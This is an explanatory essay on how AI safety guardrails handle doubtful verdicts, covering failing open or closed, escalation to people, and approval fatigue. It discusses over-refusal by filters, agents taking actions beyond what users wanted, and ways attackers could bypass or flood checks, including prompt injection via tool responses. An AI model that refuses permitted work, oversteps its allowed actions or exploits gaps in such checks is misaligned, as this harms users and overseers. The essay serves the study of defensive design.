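# What an AI safety filter should do when it cannot trust its own judgment

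## What a guardrail is and how it can doubt its own verdict

A guardrail is a filter that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block any of them. It works separately from the main model, the AI model that normally answers the user. Most guardrails are AI models too, often smaller ones, with a single task. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes that task as deciding whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Companies add guardrails because the main model's own safety training sometimes fails. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a separate filter can still catch harmful content after a new kind of attack has defeated that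 training.

Guardrails make mistakes, and sometimes there is a sign of trouble before a mistake does any harm. For example, the filter may have crashed, or the message may be in a language that its makers never tested. A guardrail's "doubt" is shorthand for such signs, some of which come from outside the filter. The system's fallback is whatever it then does instead of acting on the guardrail's ordinary verdict.

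### Where the filter sits

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI products, lists four places where a guardrail can scan. The guardrail can check the user's request before the main model reads it, or the finished answer before the user sees it. The other two places exist only in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools. The guardrail can check the action an agent proposes (the tool call) or the material that comes back (the tool response). Tool responses need checking because of prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in a web page or document that the agent will read.

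A filter's position determines how much evidence it has. A filter that checks requests has only the user's words, so it may pass an innocent-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer. A filter that checks answers can use both the request and the answer, but it may have to hold the answer back until the check finishes. When a request filter blocks a prompt in the set-up that *SelfGrader* (2026) formalises, the main model never runs and the user gets a preset message. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tried this arrangement on high-risk medical questions and found that the filter's standard refusal replaced the more considered refusals, fitted to the question, that the main models could have written.

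### From a score to a verdict

Many guardrails are language models whose makers have trained them to reply with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Behind the word lies a number. Before a language model produces a word it assigns each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and Liu and colleagues give the usual way of turning two logits into a probability. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

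probability of "unsafe" = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

With u = 1.2 and s = 0.4, the result is 0.69. The guardrail compares this score with a threshold, so it blocks the message if the threshold is 0.5 but allows it if the threshold is 0.7. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that such models do not normally show the score. They output only the verdict, using a fixed threshold, and an operator who wants the score must recover it from the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply.

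Microsoft's content filters for hosted models rate text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking begins. These ratings measure severity rather than confidence. For example, a filter can have high confidence that a remark is mildly hateful.

A guardrail can err in two ways. A wrong block, or false positive, stops a harmless request, and a wrong pass, or false negative, lets a harmful one through. Users experience repeated wrong blocks as over-refusal. Instead of error rates, testers usually report recall, the share of harmful content the guardrail catches, and specificity, the share of harmless content it allows.

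Moving the threshold for blocking reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the changes can be large. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested a version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail with a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. On 256-word texts, the guardrail caught 87.9% of harmful samples and allowed 84.8% of harmless ones when "controversial" counted as unsafe. When "controversial" counted as safe, it caught 56.5% and allowed 96.4%. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set a numerical threshold. One maximises the sum of recall (the share of harmful samples caught) and specificity (the share of harmless samples allowed). The other uses the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the guardrail catches all of those examples, regardless of how many harmless samples it also blocks.

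### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A score of 0.95 tells you how reliable a verdict is only if the guardrail is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated filter gives a set of verdicts at 90% confidence, 90% of them are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

Suppose a filter has judged 1,000 messages and people have since checked every verdict. The filter gave 800 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 640 (80%) were right, and 200 at 60% confidence, of which 120 (60%) were right. Its confidence was accurate for the second group but too high for the first, which contained 160 errors instead of the 40 expected at 95% confidence. A rule of distrusting every verdict below 70% confidence would therefore catch 80 of the filter's 240 errors and miss the other 160.

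Researchers summarize such gaps in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into confidence bands, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the verdicts. The filter above has an expected calibration error of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percentage points. Liu and colleagues, who measured nine real guardrails this way, consider anything above 10 poor.

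A filter may be well calibrated on text that resembles its training and test data but badly calibrated on text that doesn't, which is called off-distribution text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish shifts that leave the correct label unchanged, such as typed characters in place of handwritten ones, from shifts that introduce something the classifier has no label for, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes a milder case, in which all of an input's features occur in the training data but never in that combination, and it is reasonable to hope that the model will handle the input correctly.

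A guardrail abstains when it gives no verdict of its own. A designer can make it abstain when a score falls within a set band, say 0.3 to 0.7, or when an added check flags the input as unfamiliar. A fallback must then determine what happens to the message.

### Four grounds for distrusting a verdict

Suppose a pharmacy offers its customers an AI assistant protected by a guardrail trained on English. A customer sends about a thousand words in a mixture of Hindi and English, listing an elderly relative's medicines and asking which can be taken together and in what doses. The customer probably wants to avoid a dangerous combination, but someone looking for one could send much the same message.

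The guardrail may return no verdict at all. Common causes, according to penserai's documentation for its AI software gateway, include a timeout, a failed connection, a reply that the gateway cannot parse, and a provider's rate limit. Software has to check for the resulting error message. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, a request to the Azure OpenAI service still completes unfiltered, and the response includes an error entry. The penserai gateway denies the action by default. Long messages can also lead to unusable replies. When Chen and colleagues buried short samples in neutral text of about 32,000 words, they could not parse the guardrail WildGuard's replies in about 40% of cases, though most of the other guardrails had this problem rarely or never. A verdict can also be missing because nobody asked for one. In Foundry, an agent's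 own guardrail overrides that of the underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for violence on tool calls, they are not scanned for violence. Because nothing has crashed, this gap is visible only in the configuration.

A guardrail can also work normally but return a score close to its threshold, such as 0.52 for the pharmacy message when the threshold is 0.5. Which scores are borderline depends on the threshold, so if the operator has set it very low to avoid missing anything harmful, 0.1 may be borderline. If a guardrail outputs only a word, the operator must first recover the score. A middle label gives a cruder version of the same signal. In the test of Qwen3Guard on short texts, the "controversial" label was applied to about 31% of the harmful samples and 12% of the harmless ones.

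An unfamiliar input can get an extreme score rather than a middling one. Li and colleagues explain that a classifier's score reflects uncertainty about which of the known labels fits, not uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. Their cat-and-dog classifier may mislabel the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. Their work concerns images, but the distinction also applies to text. The pharmacy's guardrail could give the Hindi-English message a score of 0.03, as if it were plainly harmless. Recognising the message as unfamiliar would then require a separate detector that compares it with the training data, or a simple check of its language and length.

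A guardrail's makers may also know in advance that it often errs in some domain. The evidence is in test results and documentation, so the system only needs to recognise that a message belongs to that domain. AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its guardrails are "ineffective" in languages it does not support. Support varies by tier and type of filter. AWS has tuned and tested the Standard tier's content filters for Hindi, while the Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish. Hindi in Latin letters, as many people type it, is on the Standard tier's list for denied topics (subjects that a customer has ruled out) but not on its list for content filters. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hosted models on eight languages, not including Hindi, and cautions that quality might vary in others.

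*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guardrail for answers misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, against 4.6% in English. An earlier paper on the same family of guardrails, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), attributes drops of this kind to training, saying that a guardrail may be able to reason across languages without having been trained to tell safe from unsafe content in them. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, compared several guardrails on text that switches between languages, using F1, a measure out of 100 that combines recall with the avoidance of false alarms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, against an average of about 86 on six English test sets, and the smaller DuoGuard scored 53.1, against about 73. PolyGuard-Qwen, trained on 17 languages, still scored 90.6. The drops are only a rough guide, because the test sets differ in make-up and Bansal and Mishra work for a company with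 a competing guardrail.

Guardrails also miss more harmful content in longer texts. Chen and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of harmful samples at 256 words, 38% at about a thousand and 15% at about 32,000. Across all 15 configurations they tested, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of harmless samples allowed hardly changed. The main cause was dilution of the harmful passage by neutral text. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead, recall fell by only 18 points. For the pharmacy, this means a verdict of "safe" deserves less trust on a thousand words than on fifty.

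A guardrail's weak domain can be a subject as well as a language. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many wrong blocks and accepted them because the same biological knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends, and misuse could be catastrophic. Knowing that a guardrail is unreliable on a whole class of requests doesn't establish whether its verdict on any one of them is right.

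### Five responses to the pharmacy's message

The pharmacy could fail closed, which means blocking the message when there is no reliable verdict and giving the customer a standard refusal. It could fail open, which means letting the message through, and the main model would then answer as if the guardrail had approved. It could escalate the message to a person, in this case a pharmacist, who would read it and decide whether the assistant may answer. It could defer the decision to a stronger model, perhaps one with better Hindi. If that model finds the message harmless, the main model answers in full. Finally, it could offer reduced service, which gives the customer less than they asked for but more than a refusal. For example, the assistant might explain in general terms which kinds of medicine interact badly, leave out the doses, and add the pharmacist's telephone number.

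Deferral and reduced service are easy to confuse because both can involve a second model. In deferral, a stronger model takes over the judgment but doesn't respond to the customer. Reduced service changes what the system answers or which model answers. In one form, a less capable model, called a fallback model, answers in place of the main model after a flag. Anthropic uses this form for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Classifiers check every request, and most of the queries they block may instead receive a response from the next-most-capable model, one of the Opus series. The user can see the switch. The Opus model answers the query without reviewing the classifier's decision.

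A flag from a working classifier triggers Anthropic's fallback, and an outage or delay triggers Azure's. Neither relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a guardrail quickly and confidently mislabeled the pharmacy message as "safe", neither fallback would start.

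## Blocking or letting through when in doubt

The simplest fallbacks are to block the message (fail closed) or let it through (fail open), since neither needs a second model or any staff. Engineers argued over this choice long before language models existed, mostly for software that controls access to files and networks, and companies that build guardrails now use the same arguments.

### The case for failing closed

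Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults is that a computer system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. One reason is that nobody thinks through every case in a large system, and it is safer to refuse access in a forgotten case than to allow it. The other is that wrongful refusals are easier to discover. Someone wrongly locked out complains and the faulty rule gets repaired, whereas in ordinary use nobody may notice a faulty rule that lets the wrong person in.

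Most guardrails reverse the 1975 principle by blocking what they identify as harmful and letting everything else through. Failing closed restores some of the principle by blocking messages on which the filter has produced no usable verdict. penserai gives a similar reason for making its gateway, Acteon, fail closed by default, saying that an operator who switches on a guardrail expects it to stop unchecked actions. Earlier versions of Acteon failed open by default, so anyone able to make the check time out could get past it.

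The argument for blocking when in doubt is strongest where the harm from letting a request through can't be undone. A customer whom the filter wrongly blocks can often rephrase or go elsewhere, but nobody can take back instructions for growing a pathogen once someone has read them. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its assessments showed that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. The topic of a request doesn't distinguish such people from ordinary researchers, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous tasks look like routine research.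 It therefore also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign.

The broad block gave people in every other field earlier access than they would have had if Anthropic had held the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the block, so professional biologists are still waiting for full access. Anthropic dealt with its doubt by drawing the boundary broadly, so it didn't need the classifier, which worked normally throughout, to flag its own doubtful verdicts.

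OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed tool call with the work they have approved, deny whatever falls outside it, and block the call if that review is unavailable. For ambiguous or high-risk changes, it instead recommends pausing the agent and asking a person.

### The case for failing open

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, had serious trouble delivering that traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. An automatic update to a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots caused the failure. Like a guardrail, this classifier judges incoming requests and can stop them. Its software could not read the new file and crashed, and the network then dropped traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the network should have let traffic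 through with a passable default classification. If the software had also used sensible default values in place of the corrupted file, the worst result would have been less finely tuned bot detection.

Failing closed also hampered the response to the outage. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, went down too. It was part of the login to the company's control panel, so customers without an active session or access token could not get in to change their settings.

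Google had a similar outage on 12 June 2025. Its incident report, which the booking company Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. A policy with blank fields made the program crash repeatedly around the world, and one large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover fully. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI among the companies affected. Google promised to isolate the program's functions and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks.

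A second argument for letting requests through is that a safety filter is seldom the only protection. The main model has its own safety training, and Microsoft, for example, monitors its Azure OpenAI service for patterns of misuse separately from the content filter.

Azure's filter fails open when it is down or too slow. This rule appeared in Microsoft's *Content filtering* by October 2024, and its wording has barely changed since. The unfiltered answer arrives with status code 200, the ordinary code for success, whereas a prompt that the filter blocks produces a 400 error. Only an error entry in the filter results shows that the answer was not checked. Microsoft advises developers to look for this entry, and those who prefer to fail closed can discard any answer that carries it. If they don't look for it, their application fails open by default.

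Finally, refusing can also do harm. Suppose the pharmacy's customer is writing because the elderly relative has already taken two of the medicines together and is becoming hard to wake. A standard refusal would delay urgent help. Developers have complained of less dramatic cases on Microsoft's support forum. Elhanafy (2025) was building an agent to detect and act on signs of self-harm, and found that the content filters interfered with it even at the least strict blocking level for self-harm. Rota (2026) reported that the filter was blocking safe requests in a public-health information system. These are individual complaints about filters that were working normally, so they show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens.

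### Defaults set in error-handling code

When a call to a guardrail fails, the code that made the call determines what happens to the request, even if the programmer never considered that case. An unhandled error usually stops the request, so the system fails closed. If the programmer catches the error to keep the service running, and the code continues as though the guardrail had found nothing, the system fails open.

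Cloudflare's outage in November began with an unhandled error. The code was written for input that was always valid, and it used an instruction called unwrap that halts the program otherwise. Cloudflare has since banned unwrap outside tests and build scripts, and its teams have reviewed how each important product fails. Where possible, its systems now return to the last configuration known to work, which the company calls failing stale. Otherwise, they fail open (let traffic through) or closed (block it), depending on whether serving traffic with reduced functionality is better than not serving it. Cloudflare chose to have its bot classifier fail open.

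OpenAI publishes a library of guardrails for developers. By default, the library treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. If a developer misspelled the name, the guardrail would never run or block anything, and no outage would prompt anyone to investigate. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which nearly reverses the term's 1975 meaning, and offers a stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" that raises an error instead. Makers of electric door locks use the same terms. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock opens to let people out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut.

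One product can also have opposite defaults for different faults. Fiddler sells a guardrail that connects to LiteLLM, a gateway for language models. If the gateway cannot reach Fiddler's server, it blocks the request. If the server responds but one of its internal checks times out or crashes, the request goes through unless the operator has changed that default. An operator who knew only about the first default would think the guardrail blocked requests after every fault.

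Defaults also change between versions. According to the AISIX gateway's documentation page *Guardrail Behavior*, a guardrail that could not reach its backend used to let requests through by default, but since version 0.11.0 it blocks them by default. The fail-open setting used to have no effect on the gateway's keyword and personal-data filters. Now it does, so an operator who turned it on years ago may find after an upgrade that these filters let through messages the gateway cannot read. Uploaded files skip the guardrails whatever the setting.

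AISIX and Acteon have both moved from open to closed, and *Vigil Guard*, another add-on for the LiteLLM gateway, is closed by default. Cloudflare and Google moved from closed to open after their outages. A likely reason for the difference is that a guardrail's customers pay for a check, while Cloudflare's and Google's customers pay for a service that stays up.

### From an outage to a doubtful verdict

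These product settings apply to outages and technical errors, so they don't address borderline scores or wrong results given with high confidence. The arguments for and against them also apply when a filter is running but its judgment is only partly in doubt.

The argument from availability hardly applies to a safety filter, since low confidence in classifying a few messages doesn't endanger the rest of the service. Cloudflare's remedy of returning to the last working version wouldn't help either, because that version would probably have equally low confidence.

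An outage is also usually short, affects everyone alike and sets off alarms, whereas uncertain judgments recur in the same languages and subjects. If the pharmacy blocks every message its guardrail can't classify confidently, it will keep turning away customers who mix Hindi and English. If it lets those messages through, anyone who discovers the gap can keep using it to get around the filter.

The messages affected differ too. An outage affects ordinary traffic, whereas the messages a filter is unsure about may include a higher share of harmful ones. How much higher depends on the filter. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to a service is harmful, and that Qwen3Guard labels requests "controversial" at the same rates as in the test on short texts, about 31% of harmful ones and 12% of harmless ones. Then fewer than 3 in 1,000 "controversial" messages would be harmful. Blocking them all would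 catch about 31% of the harmful requests but stop about 12% of the service's traffic. An operator would probably let them through if the main worry were insults, but might well block them if it were nerve agents.

The argument that the main model will catch what the guardrail misses is weaker when the guardrail is in doubt than when it is down. A crash leaves the main model's safety training intact, but a message unlike anything in the guardrail's training data may also be unlike the examples used in the main model's safety training, so both layers can miss the same thing. Refusing does the same harm in both cases, since the user receives the same refusal.

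The point about coverage in fail-safe defaults applies even better to doubt than to outages, because an unfamiliar message is a case nobody thought through. The point about detection applies less well, because a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses may leave, and the pharmacy will never learn of the mistake.

### Is blocking always the safe side?

A wrong block can be dangerous, although many people who favour failing closed regard it as an inconvenience and only a wrong pass as a danger. The relative who is hard to wake is one example. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also leave things worse than before it started, for example if it has cancelled a hospital appointment and not yet booked the new one.

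*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that always returns a verdict on a text. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden text and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A perfect guard is both, so neither blocking everything, which is sound, nor passing everything, which is permissive, is enough in general. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether it is forbidden.

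No algorithm can judge every text correctly under an undecidable policy, so no guard for such a policy can be perfect. If a guard made only a finite number of mistakes, say 500, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of those 500 texts with the correct verdicts. Every guard for an undecidable policy must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through can only make mistakes by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them.

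Some policies, such as a ban on a list of phrases, are easily decidable because a program only has to search for the phrases. But a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. Consider a program that carries out a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

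The theorem gives no reason to expect a high rate of wrong blocks from any filter in use. It concerns the number of texts, not how often anyone meets them. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of outputs. This guard passes the permitted members of a finite collection that covers nearly all of the use, and blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, though, no single algorithm can build such a guard from every possible collection. Real models also stop at a maximum length, which makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an impossibly long list.

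The paper also identifies a case where a monitor can block every banned action without blocking anything else: the list of banned actions is fixed, and the monitor sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because it can wait until the program attempts a banned action. This favours checking an agent's tool calls over judging the text that leads to them. A list of banned actions doesn't help when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action, such as what the agent writes in an email.

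Amer and colleagues also make a practical objection to blocking whatever is in doubt, which doesn't depend on the theorem. A blocked text might contain a warning or remedy that somebody needed, or an unfamiliar technique that would have exposed a security flaw. They report no case of a filter withholding such a thing, but they conclude that anyone who relies on blocking for safety must also examine what it withholds, and that a policy should state which errors it tolerates, at what rate and against which adversary. Someone who favors blocking when in doubt can accept all of this. Anthropic partly met these demands for biology when it named the users who would lose out and explained why it accepted their loss, but it didn't say what error rate it would tolerate.

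### Defaults set by severity

If neither default is right everywhere, an operator can choose the default separately for each kind of harm. Amer and colleagues give a formula that shows why severity matters. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, and one such attempt in ten succeeds, a service should expect about one success in every ten million uses. Most operators could accept that rate for insults, but few could accept it for workable pathogen recipes.

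Penserai advises its customers to let a guardrail fail open only where a missed action would do more harm than a bypass of the guardrail. Its example is an advisory check on a purely internal process that must not stall when an outside AI provider goes down. Penserai also asks operators to record their reason in the configuration, so that a successor can tell the exception was deliberate.

Existing products support parts of such a policy. Azure customers can set separate blocking levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and for prompts and answers, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. These settings apply only while the filter is running, and when it fails, Azure follows the same rule for every category. AISIX lets customers vary what happens on failure. Each guardrail in a chain has its own failure setting, and most kinds have separate settings for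 requests and answers, so a company could let its profanity filter fail open and make its weapons filter fail closed. Anthropic also used a mixed policy when it launched Fable 5, blocking very broadly in biology while giving users in other fields access.

A default that depends on the category of harm works only if the operator knows the category. If a single guardrail covers every kind of harm and crashes, the operator can't tell whether the message concerned profanity or pathogens. Separate guardrails solve this for outages, since the operator knows which one failed. They are less useful for unfamiliar messages, where the filter may misjudge the subject as badly as the danger. The operator then has to rely on what is known without the filter, above all how much harm the main model could help cause. Anthropic's case for a broad block rested on Fable 5's ability to outperform experts at some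 complex biological tasks. A less capable pharmacy assistant that lets a biology question through adds far less to anyone's ability to build a weapon.

Severity also doesn't help a filter decide when both errors are grave. Elhanafy's complaint suggests that self-harm is one such category, because the people who most need an answer write messages that look most like the forbidden ones. The pharmacy's message is another case, since someone may die if the assistant gives doses to a person planning a poisoning or refuses a person trying to prevent one. The pharmacy cannot choose well between blocking the message and letting it through until it knows more about who is asking and why.

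## Sending the decision to a person

A pharmacist who receives the customer's message can find out what no filter could learn from the text. She can check whether the pharmacy dispensed these medicines, call the customer, and ask whether the relative has already taken any of them.

### What a person adds

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, separate two sources of an algorithm's uncertainty. The algorithm may have seen too few examples of a kind of post, in which case more data will help. Or harmful and harmless posts may look the same to it, and then no amount of data will help it tell them apart. Better training wouldn't help the pharmacy's filter distinguish a worried daughter from a poisoner, but a telephone call might.

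This argument supports escalation only if the reviewer can get the missing facts. A contractor who sees the same thousand words, has three minutes to decide and can't contact the customer may interpret Hindi more accurately than the filter, but has no more information about who is asking.

People can also be held responsible for their decisions. A pharmacist has professional duties and can lose her licence, so a customer harmed by her decision can hold her to account. This accountability is worth less when the person deciding has no time to think, because someone who confirms hundreds of the filter's verdicts an hour takes the blame for decisions it has, in effect, already made.

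### Learning to defer

The simplest escalation rule sends a person every message whose score falls in a middle band, regardless of whether the person would do any better than the filter. Research on "learning to defer", where "defer" usually means handing a case to a person, takes the person's accuracy into account. It builds on C. K. Chow's work from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that could decline to classify an item for a fixed penalty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern version to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

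In the modern version, a system learns both a classifier, which gives verdicts, and a "rejector", which picks the cases to hand to a person. It learns from past cases labelled with the correct answer and the person's decision. Training minimises the sum of the classifier's errors on the cases it decides, the person's errors on the cases handed over, and a penalty for consulting the person.

For a single case the logic is short. Let f be the filter's chance of being right, p the person's chance, L the loss from a wrong verdict and c the cost of asking. If a wrong block and a wrong pass cost the same, escalation pays when

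(p − f) × L > c

Suppose a wrong verdict costs the pharmacy $100 on average, and having a pharmacist review a message costs $2. If the filter is right 70% of the time and the pharmacist 95%, escalating a message avoids $25 of expected loss. On questions about an obscure herbal remedy, the filter might be right 55% of the time and the pharmacist 56%. Escalating would then avoid only $1 of expected loss, so it isn't worth the $2, even though the filter is less reliable on these questions than on the others.

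The calculation depends on knowing p, so the recorded decisions have to come from people like the eventual reviewers, who must be as accurate on the two-hundredth case of the day as on the first. The early formulations also assumed that a reviewer was always free at a fixed price. Lykouris and Weng and Saketos and colleagues dropped that assumption by adding a queue, but both papers assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

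### How a queue changes the rule

In 2023 Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep those below another, and send the rest for review. Fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts when they are busy and too few when they are idle. They can also select the wrong posts. If nearly all posts of one kind are mildly objectionable, a reviewer learns little from checking another. A kind that is harmless on average may still include a few very harmful posts that only a reviewer would notice.

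Their alternative estimates the loss from leaving a post to the algorithm for as long as the post would stay up. The post goes to a reviewer only if a weighted version of that loss is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation, they cut the staff from nine reviewers to two for 1,000 of every 5,000 time periods. The new rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark throughout. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that accounted for the changing staff numbers.

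Saketos and colleagues study a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts, and their formula shows how much the threshold for passing one on can change with the experts' backlog. In their experiments, the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. At the end of a run, when no new cases will arrive, the model should send an idle expert any question it has less than about a 69% chance of getting right. With seven cases already waiting, the figure drops to about 9%, so the model should give the user some answers that it would have sent to an idle expert.

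### The rule for expired cases

If a service receives a million requests a day and escalates 0.5% of them, people must review 5,000 cases a day. At three minutes each, that takes 250 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on these cases can review 120, so the service needs 42 reviewers.

Now suppose an unfamiliar kind of input, such as new slang, becomes common and the number of escalated cases triples to 15,000 a day. The reviewers still get through about 5,000, leaving 10,000 unreviewed each day. The 42 reviewers can handle 5,040 cases a day, only 40 more than normally arrive. Even if the surge lasted a single day, they would need about 250 days to catch up, while a staff of 50 would catch up in nine days.

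Users won't wait nine days for a chatbot's answer, so the service needs a rule for cases that expire before a reviewer reads them. During the surge, this rule applies to two-thirds of escalated cases. Unless the service has another fallback, the rule must either block expired cases or let them through. A company that says people review its doubtful cases is therefore failing closed or failing open on most of them during the surge, whether or not it chose to. If the rule lets expired cases through, attackers also have a reason to flood the queue.

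The company could instead tell its reviewers to spend one minute on each case. All 15,000 would then get a human verdict, but a less accurate one.

### The San Francisco power cut

Doubts that share a cause tend to arise at the same time, so requests for human review can surge. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests created a backlog. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported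 that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo (2026) described the timing in a filing to California's regulator. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their normal number and replies slowed. Each car waits for its reply, so some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

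The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing the following March, reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. The city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

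Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A remote worker can usually answer such a request promptly, but one event caused a large part of the fleet to send requests within the same hour, and a company that staffs for the average day is not prepared for that. A car whose request went unanswered was required to wait. This was a form of failing closed, and it created a hazard of its own when the car was in the middle of a junction.

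The order of the replies may also have mattered. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some cars were blocking others, so a car might get its answer and still be unable to move. He also speculated, without inside knowledge, that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. A person at the company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations at individual junctions. Similarly, a guardrail's operator could group escalated messages that resemble one another and have someone decide on a rule for the group.

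### Approval fatigue

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they approve whatever they see. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in its original mode asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. A fixed rule triggers these requests, not a filter that is unsure of its judgment, but the user's task is the same as a reviewer's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

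Since most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains the fall, but even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful.

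Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check, and edits inside the project folder skip it too because the user can inspect and undo them later. The classifier judges everything else from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

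A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors at both stages:

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff members' agents | Wrong blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrong passes | 6.6% | 17% |
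| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Wrong passes | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is rough because it comes from 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) isn't consent to overwrite its history.

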